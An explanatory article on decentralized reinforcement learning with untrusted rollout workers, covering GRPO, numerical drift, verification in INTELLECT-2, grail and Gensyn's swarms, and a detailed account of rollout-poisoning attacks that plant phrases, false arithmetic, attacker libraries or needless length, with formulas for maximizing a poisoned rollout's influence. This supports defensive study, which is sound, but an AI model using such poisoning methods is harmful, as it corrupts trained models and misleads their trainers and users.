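# Untrusted rollout workers in decentralized reinforcement learning: verifying their work and guarding against poisoning

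## How reinforcement learning uses rollouts, and why outsiders are asked to produce them

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each complete attempt is called a *rollout*. Most AI companies generate rollouts on hardware they own or rent. A few projects use decentralized reinforcement learning, in which rollouts come from many independent machines, called *workers*, that belong to volunteers or paid strangers. These workers often connect over a *permissionless* network, which anyone can join without proving who they are.

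The main example is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained in 2025 on rollouts from machines contributed by members of the public. The grail network also buys rollouts from outsiders and runs on Bittensor, an open network that pays people for computing work. Researchers at Gensyn have studied groups of machines that swap rollouts. In all these cases, the people who train the model do not control the machines that generate its training text, so a dishonest or broken machine can insert its own text into the training data.

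### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate, much simpler program called the sampler then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores. The sampler has a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. Reinforcement learning needs some of this variety because it learns from the differences between several answers to the same prompt.

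The randomness comes from a number generator that starts from a seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR*, a paper on checking other parties' model runs, that sampling with the same scores and the same seed always produces the same token. Any difference between two runs with the same seed must therefore come from the scores.

### One step of GRPO

INTELLECT-2 and Gensyn's experiments both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step begins with a prompt, such as a math problem with a known answer. The current model writes a *group* of rollouts for that prompt, and a rule-based program gives each a reward: 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, the program runs the submitted code against a set of tests. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) gave no partial credit for passing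 some of the tests, because partial credit rewards tricks such as memorizing the public test cases. This kind of program checks the final answer and perhaps the formatting, but not the reasoning in between.

GRPO then converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how far the rollout stands above or below its own group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

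In a group of 16 rollouts, the size that INTELLECT-2 used, 4 correct answers give a mean reward of 4/16 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, as does the sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The other common convention divides by 15 instead of 16 and gives 1.68 and −0.56.

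The same arithmetic for other groups of 16 shows how much depends on the company a rollout keeps:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A lone correct answer to a hard problem carries more than twice the weight of a correct answer in the worked example. That is sensible when the answer is honest, and it also means that a worker who can reliably produce correct answers to hard problems has a strong grip on the model. When all the rewards are equal the advantages vanish, and the group teaches nothing although somebody has paid to generate it. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such a group degenerate. (Real rewards can be messier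 than 0 and 1. INTELLECT-2 also subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which a rollout missed a requested length, so a correct answer that ran 1,000 tokens over earned 0.7.)

The last step is to update the model. For each token in a rollout, the trainer divides the token's probability under the model being updated by its probability before the update, then multiplies that ratio by the rollout's advantage. Training adjusts the model to increase the sum of these products, which makes tokens more likely in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely in rollouts with a negative one. A limit on the ratio (1.2 for positive advantages in INTELLECT-2) keeps a single update from changing the model too much.

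GRPO in this form applies one number to the whole rollout. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but INTELLECT-2 rewarded only the outcome. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), Gensyn's study of attacks on this kind of training, traces the weakness it exploits to applying one number to the whole rollout. If a rollout reaches the right answer but also contains an irrelevant sentence, the update reinforces that sentence as much as the reasoning.

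The formula also does not require that the model wrote the text. Jaghouar and colleagues computed the "before" probabilities on their own training cluster, using the model as it was at the start of the update, partly because the probabilities from the generating software were not numerically stable. The trainer therefore does not have to rely on the workers' figures, but the ratio starts at 1 for any text, including text that a person typed. GRPO treats every rollout as the model's own work unless a separate check establishes where it came from.

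INTELLECT-2 repeated this on a large scale. Each round used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts, and the trainer made eight updates from them in batches of 512. The workers then needed the new *checkpoint* (the saved weights of the improved model) for a later round.

### Why rollouts are the part to hand out

The first reason is that rollouts take most of the computation. Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 spent about 4.5 times as much computation on generating rollouts as on training from them, though elsewhere they round this to 4 to 1. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) reports that in recent large runs, rollouts occupied 80 to 84% of the GPUs, the processors that run such models; one run assigned them 4,096 of its 4,864 GPUs. The share of time varies more, because it depends heavily on the workload and rises when the model reasons at length. Gholipour and colleagues cite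 earlier studies in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step, the last with long outputs. In their own tests, which used shorter answers like those of a commercial product, rollouts took 49% of the time, or 58% with long reasoning.

Discarding rollouts also increases the number needed. INTELLECT-2's trainer discarded groups with zero advantages and kept requesting rollouts until it had a full batch of useful ones. Jaghouar and colleagues call this convenient because it gives more outside machines work.

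Rollout generation is also unusually easy to divide among machines. A worker needs nothing from the other workers, even those answering the same prompt. Conventional training across several machines requires them to repeatedly exchange data on the scale of the model, whereas Blagoev and colleagues note that here the machines exchange only text. At four bytes a token, a rollout of 10,000 tokens comes to about 40 kilobytes. INTELLECT-2's workers also attached a code for checking the rollout. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the code, gives its size as 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which adds about 80 kilobytes to a rollout of that length.

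Most of the data travels from the trainer to the workers. INTELLECT-2 sent every worker 62 gigabytes of weights for each new checkpoint, which took 14 minutes on average. Training continued during the transfer, so the workers always generated rollouts with a model at least two steps behind the trainer's. Rollouts from such an outdated model are *off-policy*. In a trial with a much smaller model, of 1.5 billion parameters, Jaghouar and colleagues found that the reward curve matched that of ordinary training with a lag of up to four steps. Without this tolerance for lag, workers with slow home connections would be of little use.

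The same division of labour can use hired machines. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes such a system across several regions, with a central trainer, a mixture of GPU types and updates that contain only the changed weights. The reason to use outsiders is that they may be cheaper. *Gumbel Substitution* makes that case for a permissionless network, and its method runs on a part of Bittensor that pays independent operators for each token that passes verification. Payment by the token also gives operators a reason to spend less on producing each one. Ong and colleagues list ways that anyone running a model for somebody else can save money, such as storing its numbers at lower precision or substituting a smaller model.

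### Why checking can cost less than generating

A model writes text one token at a time, because each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next. This is called *decode*. When the text already exists, the model can process all the tokens together in a single pass, called *prefill*. Prefill uses the same mathematical operations as decode, and it yields the scores and internal values for every position in the text.

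Decoding is slower than prefill because the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from main memory to its arithmetic units at every step. For INTELLECT-2 the weights take up about 62 gigabytes, and a worker that writes a single 10,000-token rollout fetches them 10,000 times. *SortedRL* (2026), a system for speeding up rollouts, also identifies memory bandwidth as the main constraint, and gives 15 to 20 minutes as typical for one round of rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In a prefill, the same fetched weights serve many tokens at once. A *validator*, the machine that checks workers' rollouts, can therefore run the finished text through its own copy of the model in a prefill and compare the results with the worker's submission.

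It is unclear how much this saves. Karvonen and colleagues report that prefill has three to five times the throughput of decode in practice, while Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. The figures probably measure different things. A GPU that generates many rollouts in parallel can share each fetch of the weights among them, which narrows the gap in throughput, but the wait for any single rollout stays long. The lower figure is safer for estimating GPU time, and it implies that checking every rollout would take between a fifth and a third of the time spent generating them. INTELLECT-2's validators usually finished within a minute, but they checked only a random portion of the submissions. Validators still need hardware that can hold the full model.

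### Numerical drift

Two honest workers running the same model on the same prompt often get different results, so a worker's computation can't be verified by repeating it and requiring an identical result.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. If that number is three, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But adding the two fours first gives a total of 1,238, which rounds to 1,240, so the order of addition changes the answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example in which eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different totals when a program shuffled their order. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps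 between two and three decimal digits, and every step of the computation involves long sums.

Several ordinary things change the order of addition. Thinking Machines identifies batch size, the number of requests that a machine processes together, as the main cause. *Kernels*, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, divide up a sum differently when the batch size changes, so an answer can depend on how busy the machine was. Ong and colleagues also cite the GPU model, its software version, the implementation of particular layers and the way several GPUs share the work. Prefill and decode can also add the same numbers in different orders, so a validator that uses prefill may see small discrepancies even on the worker's own hardware.

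There is some disagreement over the mechanism. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changes in operation order to how parallel threads are scheduled. Thinking Machines rejects this as the main explanation, and shows that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gives identical bits. That evidence seems strong. If Thinking Machines is right, drift is determined by hardware and workload rather than chance, but a validator cannot observe either on a stranger's machine.

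Yuan and colleagues show how differences in the last digit can change the text that follows. In one run, the model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. At temperature 0, the two runs choose different words, and their texts differ from there on. When Thinking Machines sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

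Long reasoning leaves more room for such splits. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in twelve set-ups that differed only in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy on a thirty-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That is only two or three answers, but the variation disappeared when the model ran with 32-bit numbers.

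A validator that regenerated each rollout and required identical text would therefore often reject honest workers. Comparing ordinary cryptographic hashes of internal values has the same problem, since a one-bit difference changes the entire hash. Kernels that fix the order of addition can make runs identical on matching machines, but a permissionless network includes many kinds of hardware. Most practical checks so allow some *numerical drift*, the differences that arise between honest machines, but the margin must be narrow enough to reject output from a model that takes less compute.

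Drift also causes problems in training. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, reward collapsed partway through a run that ignored the mismatch between the generating and training software, while a run with a standard correction went smoothly.

### What a trainer needs to know about a rollout

A worker may have run the wrong model, such as an old checkpoint, a compressed copy or something else altogether. To detect this, a validator can check whether internal values from its own prefill match those the worker submitted, within the margin for drift.

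A match in the internal values does not establish that the tokens were sampled from the correct model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a provider who writes arbitrary text, runs the correct model over it and submits the resulting values, which match perfectly even though the model did not generate the text.

Text can be unsafe to learn from even when it was honestly sampled from the trained model. In one of their attacks, Blagoev and colleagues had the model answer each question 80 times and submitted the longest of the answers with the highest reward. Although the model had written every token, training on these answers led the other participants' models to produce long-winded answers, more than twice their usual length.

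## Choosing which parts of the training outsiders may run

A worker can falsify only what it produces or reports, so the system's designer must first decide which jobs to assign to outsiders. The jobs include generating text, choosing the prompts, holding the correct answers, computing the rewards, deciding which rollouts to accept and updating the model. INTELLECT-2 and grail both updated the model on a central trainer, but they handled rewards and checks differently. In Gensyn's swarms, every participant trains its own model.

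### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025, after two weeks of training runs that started from the open reasoning model QwQ-32B. The company kept the trainer and validators on machines it trusted and let outsiders generate the rollouts.

To join the network, a machine's owner installed Prime Intellect's software, which inspected the hardware and registered the machine on a shared ledger. A central program called the orchestrator looked for new registrations and sent each suitable machine a signed invitation. The company could block any machine it chose, although Jaghouar and colleagues describe the network as permissionless. They acknowledge that the orchestrator was a single point of failure, and planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer design.

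Each round then went as follows:

1. The trainer sent a new checkpoint to a set of relay servers, and the workers downloaded it from there. Each worker compared a checksum of its copy with the trainer's. If they differed, it discarded the copy and tried the next checkpoint, since a second download would probably finish too late to be useful.
2. The worker asked a central counter which step still needed rollouts. It drew its prompts from 285,000 mathematics and programming problems, using a seed computed from its own address, the step number and the number of files it had already submitted.
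3. The worker generated the rollouts and graded them. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on its own machine. It also computed an activation fingerprint, a short code that lets a validator check which model ran, which slowed generation by about 1%.
4. The worker uploaded a file of results. Validators checked a random portion of the submissions before training. They compared fingerprints, reproduced the choice of prompts from the seed, and confirmed that the reported rewards and advantages fell within an allowed range.
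5. The trainer read the accepted files. A worker whose file failed lost its place in the pool and suffered a financial penalty, known as *slashing*.

The validators did not regrade the answers. As Jaghouar and colleagues describe the checks, a worker that gave a wrong answer a reward of 1 would have passed, because 1 is a permitted value. Because the validators only sampled the files, some presumably reached the trainer without being checked individually.

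Checking before training took little time. When the prompts asked for short reasoning, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the workers had the new weights, validation usually took less than a minute, and a full batch was ready after 22 minutes. A training step also took about 22 minutes, so the trainer's GPUs were rarely idle.

The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

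| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues give no error margins for these scores. They attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already undergone, and the drop on IFEval to training only on mathematics and code. The model also didn't learn to keep to a requested length. Rewards on the training problems rose significantly, however, so the run is stronger evidence that the training system works than that using outside workers produces a better model.

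### grail-v0

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes the first working version of grail. The undated post cites a paper from October 2025, so it comes from that month or later. Like INTELLECT-2, grail-v0 had one central trainer and a set of validators, but it paid its workers, which Bittensor calls miners. The trainer, validators and miners exchanged files through a commercial storage service.

The system ran in windows of about six minutes. In each window, the workers downloaded the checkpoint published at the end of the previous window, answered the prompts assigned to them and uploaded the results. In the next window, the validators checked a sample of those rollouts by recomputing the rewards, confirming the prompts and testing whether the right model had run. The trainer learned from the same rollouts during that window, without waiting for the validators to finish.

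The trainer could therefore learn from a bad rollout before anybody had checked it. Instead of checking rollouts first, it accepted them only from workers with a good record in earlier windows. Templar Research argue that a trusted worker who began to cheat could affect only one window before losing its standing, and report that such an episode did not destabilize training in their experiments. This offers some reassurance about crude sabotage but little about a worker that wants to plant a particular behavior, since a subtle change may not destabilize training and a later ban does not undo an update. A worker can also build up a good record in order to be trusted before it cheats.

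The trainer applied its own filter because workers supplied three to four times as many rollouts as it could use. It discarded groups whose rewards were all equal and ranked the others, preferring those with more reward per token and more variation in their advantages. Workers' output varied widely. A single A100 (a data-center GPU) running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts in a window, while the most productive worker submitted more than 7,000.

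In the main experiment, Templar Research trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on competition mathematics for 100 windows. Its single-attempt success rate on training problems rose from about 3% to 41%. On outside tests, its score rose from 12.7% to 47.6% on the MATH benchmark and from 57.9% to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Some of the early progress may have come from learning the expected answer format. Before this training, the model already solved more than half of GSM8K when given four examples, so the initial 3% probably understated its ability.

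### Gensyn's swarms

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, introduced a method called Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization (SAPO) that has no central trainer. Each machine, or node, has its own model and its own questions with known answers. In each round, the node:

1. picks some of its questions and writes several answers to each;
2. broadcasts questions to the other nodes, together with the correct answers, its own attempts and instructions for checking them;
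3. assembles a training set from its own rollouts and a selection of those it has received;
4. computes the rewards itself and updates its own model.

Each node in the swarm chooses which rollouts to learn from, and nobody decides for all of them which are acceptable. Nodes exchange rollouts as plain text, so the receiver can treat them as if its own model had written them, however unlikely that model was to produce them. Amico and colleagues note that even a human could supply answers.

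They tested SAPO with eight copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on automatically generated puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Every node trained on eight questions per round, and the experiment varied how many came from other nodes:

| Own questions | Questions from others | Total reward over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

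Nodes that trained on an even mixture of their own and shared data collected 94% more reward than nodes that trained alone. But the comparison favored sharing, because nodes could remove uninformative groups from the shared pool, whereas isolated nodes had to train on everything they generated. When nodes took six of their eight questions from others, their performance oscillated as they learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from the answers of worse ones and nodes were taking more from the pool than they put in.

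RL Swarm, a public demonstration, attracted thousands of participants, some with ordinary laptops. Its nodes picked shared rollouts at random, without removing uninformative ones. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters still did better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, which suggests that sharing helped them. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, which started out stronger, did not noticeably benefit from the swarm.

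The nodes in these experiments were cooperating. Amico and colleagues leave filtering rollouts in large swarms, "where trust cannot be assumed", to future work.

The three systems divide the work like this:

| Job | INTELLECT-2 | grail-v0 | Gensyn's swarm (SAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Formula seeded with the worker's address | System assigns them to each worker | Each node, for its own rollouts |
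| Holding the answers | Workers | Workers and validators | The node that asks, which then broadcasts them |
| Computing rewards | Workers; validators check only the range | Workers; validators recompute a sample | Each node, for its own training set |
| Accepting rollouts | Validators, before training | Validators, while training is under way | Each node, for itself |
| Updating the model | Central trainer | Central trainer | Each node, on its own model |

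### Whole groups or shared groups

GRPO compares the rollouts within a group, so it matters who generates them. In a *vertical* arrangement, one worker generates every rollout for a prompt. In a *horizontal* arrangement, several workers each generate some of them.

A vertical worker controls the average against which the trainer measures its rollouts. To give one text as much influence as possible, the worker can submit it with 15 wrong answers, which gives the text an advantage of 3.87. In a horizontal group where the other 15 rollouts come from honest workers and 8 of those rollouts are correct, the same text would be one of 9 correct answers and have an advantage of only 0.88. The drawback of the horizontal arrangement is that the trainer can't use a group until several machines of different speeds have all finished.

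SAPO, INTELLECT-2 and grail all appear to be vertical, meaning that one worker writes the whole group of answers to a question. In SAPO's experiments, each node wrote eight answers to each of its own questions. INTELLECT-2's workers reported advantages as well as rewards, and a worker needs the whole group to compute an advantage. grail assigned prompts to individual workers.

A builder must also decide whether all workers run the same model. If they do, a validator can load the current checkpoint and repeat the computation. SAPO lets nodes run different models, so people can join with whatever hardware they have, but a validator then has no single checkpoint to compare against. Even if the models start out identical, they soon diverge because each node trains its own. A validator would need the current weights of every node it wanted to check.

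### How much delay training tolerates

INTELLECT-2's lag of at least two steps followed from its timings. When the prompts asked for long reasoning, workers needed about 29 minutes after the 14-minute checkpoint download to fill a batch with checked rollouts, while the trainer finished a step in about 21 minutes. The trainer therefore completed roughly two steps in the 43 minutes it took to get a full batch from a new checkpoint.

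In the preliminary trial, a 1.5-billion-parameter model tolerated a lag of four steps with answers limited to 2,048 tokens. The main run used a model about twenty times larger and allowed answers of about 32,000 tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues did not repeat the comparison at 32 billion parameters, and larger models were less stable in their other experiments. The trial makes a lag of two steps look reasonable, but it does not show that large models tolerate four.

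Templar Research compared grail with a conventional system that collected fresh rollouts for every update. Rollouts in grail could be up to eight updates old, yet the two learning curves were nearly the same and the final scores were similar. Templar Research acknowledges that the comparison used only one run of each system, too few for statistical significance. However, five of its internal runs with the same settings ended at nearly the same performance.

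The four steps and the eight updates probably measure lag in different units. Each step in the main INTELLECT-2 run consisted of eight updates, so even the run's normal lag of two steps may have exceeded the largest lag in grail.

grail also used a modified form of GRPO. The usual token-by-token probability ratios become noisy when the rollouts are old, especially in long answers, so grail used one ratio for the whole rollout, adjusted for its length. *GEPO* describes another training method designed to withstand network delays. Companies that control all their own hardware accept some delay too: Prime Intellect calls asynchronous training the only practical way to scale up long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, because otherwise every step waits for the slowest rollout.

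Rollouts are easier to check before use when training can tolerate delay. grail's 100 windows contained about 320 updates, so waiting for the validators would have made each rollout one window older, or a little over three updates. Templar Research did not test this, but its results suggest that the wait would have harmed learning only slightly.

### Who still uses outside workers

By late 2026, none of the three projects appears to be training a model on rollouts from the public.

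Prime Intellect's next major model, INTELLECT-3, has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The company trained it on 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which looks like conventional training in a data center. FriendliAI's *INTELLECT 3.1* describes that later model as INTELLECT-3 with additional reinforcement learning, and mentions no outside contributors. Prime Intellect now also sells training as a service. In an NVIDIA tutorial, customers pay Prime Intellect to run the rollouts, the training and the finished model on its own infrastructure.

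Gensyn continued RL Swarm until at least November 2025, when its list of updates records the introduction of CodeZero, a programming environment. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* explains that participants ran 0.5-billion-parameter models in CodeZero, while a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted whether the models' code was correct and assigned rewards. The official swarms have since stopped. Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* refers visitors to community-run swarms or to Delphi, a prediction-market product, and Gensyn's *machines that predict the future* describes the company's mission as forecasting.

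Grail's history is harder to establish. The TAO Daily was still reporting progress on it in February 2026. Grail's documentation describes a later version in which workers wrote GPU kernels, and Grail's *Miner Setup* lists programming and mathematics tasks. The documentation also describes training on "validated rollouts", which could mean that the trainer had begun to wait for the validators. But the grail-v0 post used a similar phrase, "verified rollouts", for a system that did not wait, so the wording is weak evidence of a change.

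In April 2026 the team behind grail, by then called Covenant AI, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder complained that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the network and had cut off payments to the team's projects. According to index.vn, Steeves said that Covenant's three projects were not running at the time. Covenant promised new work elsewhere, but it is unclear whether any of it involves outside rollout workers.

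Other projects on Bittensor still use outsiders. *Bittensor Subnet 47* describes a network where outsiders perform both the rollouts and the updates, training additions to a 4-billion-parameter model. They submit 10,000 rows of evidence, of which validators audit 320. Covenant also had outsiders train a larger model, though with ordinary training on text instead of reinforcement learning. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, reports that about 20 participants helped train this 72-billion-parameter model, each with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, so an outside worker can evidently be a well-equipped business as well as a hobbyist.

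### What a worker can still falsify

Some workers cheat to save computation. They can run a smaller model or a compressed copy of the correct one, keep an old checkpoint instead of downloading the new one, cut answers short, or resubmit old rollouts. Templar Research encountered this in grail's early deployment, when workers generated text with a small model and then ran the correct model over it to produce valid fingerprints.

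Other workers want pay they have not earned. grail paid for the number of valid rollouts, and Templar Research found workers altering the first few tokens of an answer to insert a shortcut or the solution. The model then had little left to reason about and finished quickly, which let the worker submit more answers. A model trained on these short answers may learn to skip the reasoning, so a worker interested only in money can do the same damage as one who means harm. Workers also have a reason to report false rewards when payment or acceptance depends on correct answers. If the payment formula favors small contributors, one operator can pose as many separate workers.

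A saboteur can be less careful. A hostile worker can submit a file that crashes the trainer's software, flood the relay servers with requests, or assign high rewards to wrong answers so that the model learns to give them more often. INTELLECT-2 checked file formats and limited requests, but its only defense against false rewards was the range check. In a SAPO swarm, an attacker can also send out a question with a false answer attached, and any node that grades with that answer will reward the wrong rollouts.

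A worker who wants to plant a behavior in the model needs rollouts that pass the checks and earn a high reward, or the trainer will not reinforce them. The worker may therefore report everything accurately and tamper only with the text of the rollouts, or with the choice of which honest rollouts to submit.

Honest faults can produce the same evidence as any of these. A worker that missed an update looks like one avoiding the download, and software that loads the weights at the wrong precision looks like deliberate compression. A bug in the grading code produces false rewards. Even on hardware the trainer controls, the cause can be hard to find. Jaghouar and colleagues saw training collapse when they used a standard tool for speeding up model code. They suspected a single faulty kernel, but eventually just turned the tool off. A validator examining a stranger's file has much less information.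 INTELLECT-2 removed and penalized the worker whatever the cause, so honest workers had good reason to verify each checkpoint before using it.

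## What poisoned rollouts do to the trained model

A *poisoned rollout* earns a high reward while teaching the model something the trainer does not want. Such rollouts are easy to write when the reward depends only on the final answer, as in Blagoev and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

### How a correct answer carries other text with it

A worker might submit a solution to a shopping problem that opens with "All hail to the thief" and then does the sums correctly. If most rollouts in the group failed, this one has a large positive advantage, which GRPO also applies to the five irrelevant words at the start.

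Those five words get a stronger push than the sums do. At the first update, the push on a token's score is the advantage multiplied by 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gave the token. A token the model expected with 99% probability gets about a hundredth of the push that a completely unexpected one gets. Much of a correct solution is text the model might have written anyway, so it changes the model little. The model would almost never have written an inserted phrase on its own, so that phrase gets nearly the full push.

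After a few updates, the honest participants' models start to write the phrase themselves. Blagoev and colleagues describe how it then spreads through the network in the honest participants' rollouts as well as the attacker's. The reward program gives a correct answer the same score with or without the phrase, so ordinary training creates no pressure to remove it.

### The *Hail to the Thief* experiments

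Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four participants, each training its own copy of the same model. One of the four was an attacker, who produced 25% of the rollouts, all malicious. Each iteration used 32 prompts with 12 rollouts per prompt, or 384 in total. The honest participants accepted every rollout they received. For mathematics, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. For programming, they trained a coding model of the same size to solve mathematical problems by writing Python. Each experiment ran for 100 iterations, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

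| Planted behavior | What the attacker submitted | Groups | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Correct solutions with the phrase at the front | Shared with honest workers | Nearly 100% of rollouts within about 40 iterations |
| False arithmetic | Solutions stating that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5 | Written by the attacker alone | Success rate levelled off at about 90% |
| Unwanted library | Working programs that import the attacker's library | Shared with honest workers | Over 50% |
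| Needless length | The longest of the model's own high-reward answers | Written by the attacker alone | Answers more than twice as long |

The inserted phrase could be almost anything. Blagoev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a string of nonsense words at the start of every sentence. In the first 15 iterations, the honest models often produced the string with a word or two off.

The false arithmetic needed more care, because a wrong sum would normally lead to a wrong answer and no reward. So the attacker's solutions stated that 2 × 2 is 5 and then carried on as if they had written 4. The honest models learned the false statement but did not always learn to ignore it. In one example, a model calculated that two people took 2 + 2 = 5 rides, multiplied by the price of a ride and got the wrong total. The honest models' accuracy fell significantly on held-out questions that needed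 this sum. The success rate stayed below 100% partly because the models sometimes wrote another wrong sum, such as 2 + 2 = 3. Blagoev and colleagues counted these as failed attacks, although such errors would still matter to a trainer.

The figure for the unwanted library probably understates the danger too. Blagoev and colleagues counted programs as failed attacks if they imported the library but never used it, or if they called a function it did not have. But Python runs a library's code when a program imports it, so an attacker may not care what the rest of the program does. The library's owner can also keep it harmless during training and change it after the model's release. The attack does require the library to be installed on the grading machine, because otherwise the program crashes and gets no reward.

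In the length attack, Blagoev and colleagues limited the prompt and answer to a combined 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit to 1,536 did not make the answers much longer. The attack had a much stronger effect when the attacker and the honest workers shared groups, but the experiments do not show why.

A trainer who watches only the average reward might miss some poisoning. The honest models' rewards dropped significantly during the library attack but only slightly during the phrase attack.

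Blagoev and colleagues repeated all four attacks on a 3-billion-parameter model. Most attacks took longer to work, but success rates still passed 50% after 20 iterations. The researchers attribute the delay to the larger model's better answers, which reduce a poisoned rollout's advantage. The library attack remained weak, while the length attack worked much better than before, perhaps because larger models can write longer chains of reasoning.

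Blagoev and colleagues also tested the phrase and length attacks when the attacker had no access to the correct answers, and both worked as well as before. The attacker generated several solutions to each problem, took the most common answer as its guess and submitted a poisoned solution with that answer. The problems were easy enough for the most common answer to be a good guess. On harder problems the guess would be wrong more often, but the attacker could use a stronger model than the one in training to make its guesses.

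### How much of a group has to be poisoned

A single poisoned rollout in a group of failures has a very high advantage, but it gives the model only one rollout's worth of text to learn from. If the attacker adds copies, the model has more poisoned text to learn from, but the group's average reward also rises, which lowers the advantage of each copy.

Let p be the poisoned share of the group. Assume that every poisoned rollout earns 1 and every honest one earns 0, as might happen with a weak model and hard problems. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

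advantage of a poisoned rollout = (1 − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

Blagoev and colleagues measure the total effect by multiplying this advantage by the share:

p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p))

The result is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. It falls slowly on either side, to 0.4 at p = 0.2 and 0.28 when one rollout in twelve is poisoned. In a group of 16, the advantages of eight poisoned copies add up to 8, compared with 3.87 for a single copy.

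Honest rollouts usually do better than zero. If a share h of them succeed, the mean reward becomes m = p + (1 − p)h, and the total effect is p × √((1 − m)/m):

| Poisoned share of the group | No honest success | 40% honest success | 80% honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Blagoev and colleagues modeled the honest rewards as a bell curve instead of zeros and ones, and similarly found that the effect weakens as the honest models improve but is still considerable at an average reward of 0.4. An attacker therefore gains most by acting early in training or by choosing problems the model still often gets wrong.

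### Why control of whole groups helps

In a horizontal arrangement, several workers fill each group, so an attacker with 5% of the workers supplies about 5% of each group. In a vertical arrangement, one worker writes the whole group, so the same attacker controls 5% of the groups. It can poison half the rollouts in each of those groups and make the rest failures, which gives the maximum effect of 0.5 however good the honest models are.

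The experiments seem consistent with this. When Blagoev and colleagues reduced the attacker's share, the phrase attack in shared groups stopped working once the share was very low, but the false-arithmetic attack in whole groups hardly weakened.

However, this comparison changes both the attack and the arrangement. When the formula is applied to the whole batch, whole groups are better by this measure only if the honest success rate is above roughly 80%. With whole groups, an attacker with 5% of the workers has an average effect of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. With shared groups, the effect is 0.058 when 40% of honest rollouts succeed and 0.016 when 90% do.

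The choice of prompts probably explains more. The false-arithmetic attacker submitted only questions that require adding or multiplying 2 and 2, so a few of its groups could make up much of what the models learned about that sum. Blagoev and colleagues could therefore run the attack only in the vertical arrangement, where each worker picks its own questions. Assigning the prompts, as INTELLECT-2 and grail did, can remove most of this advantage even when one worker writes whole groups.

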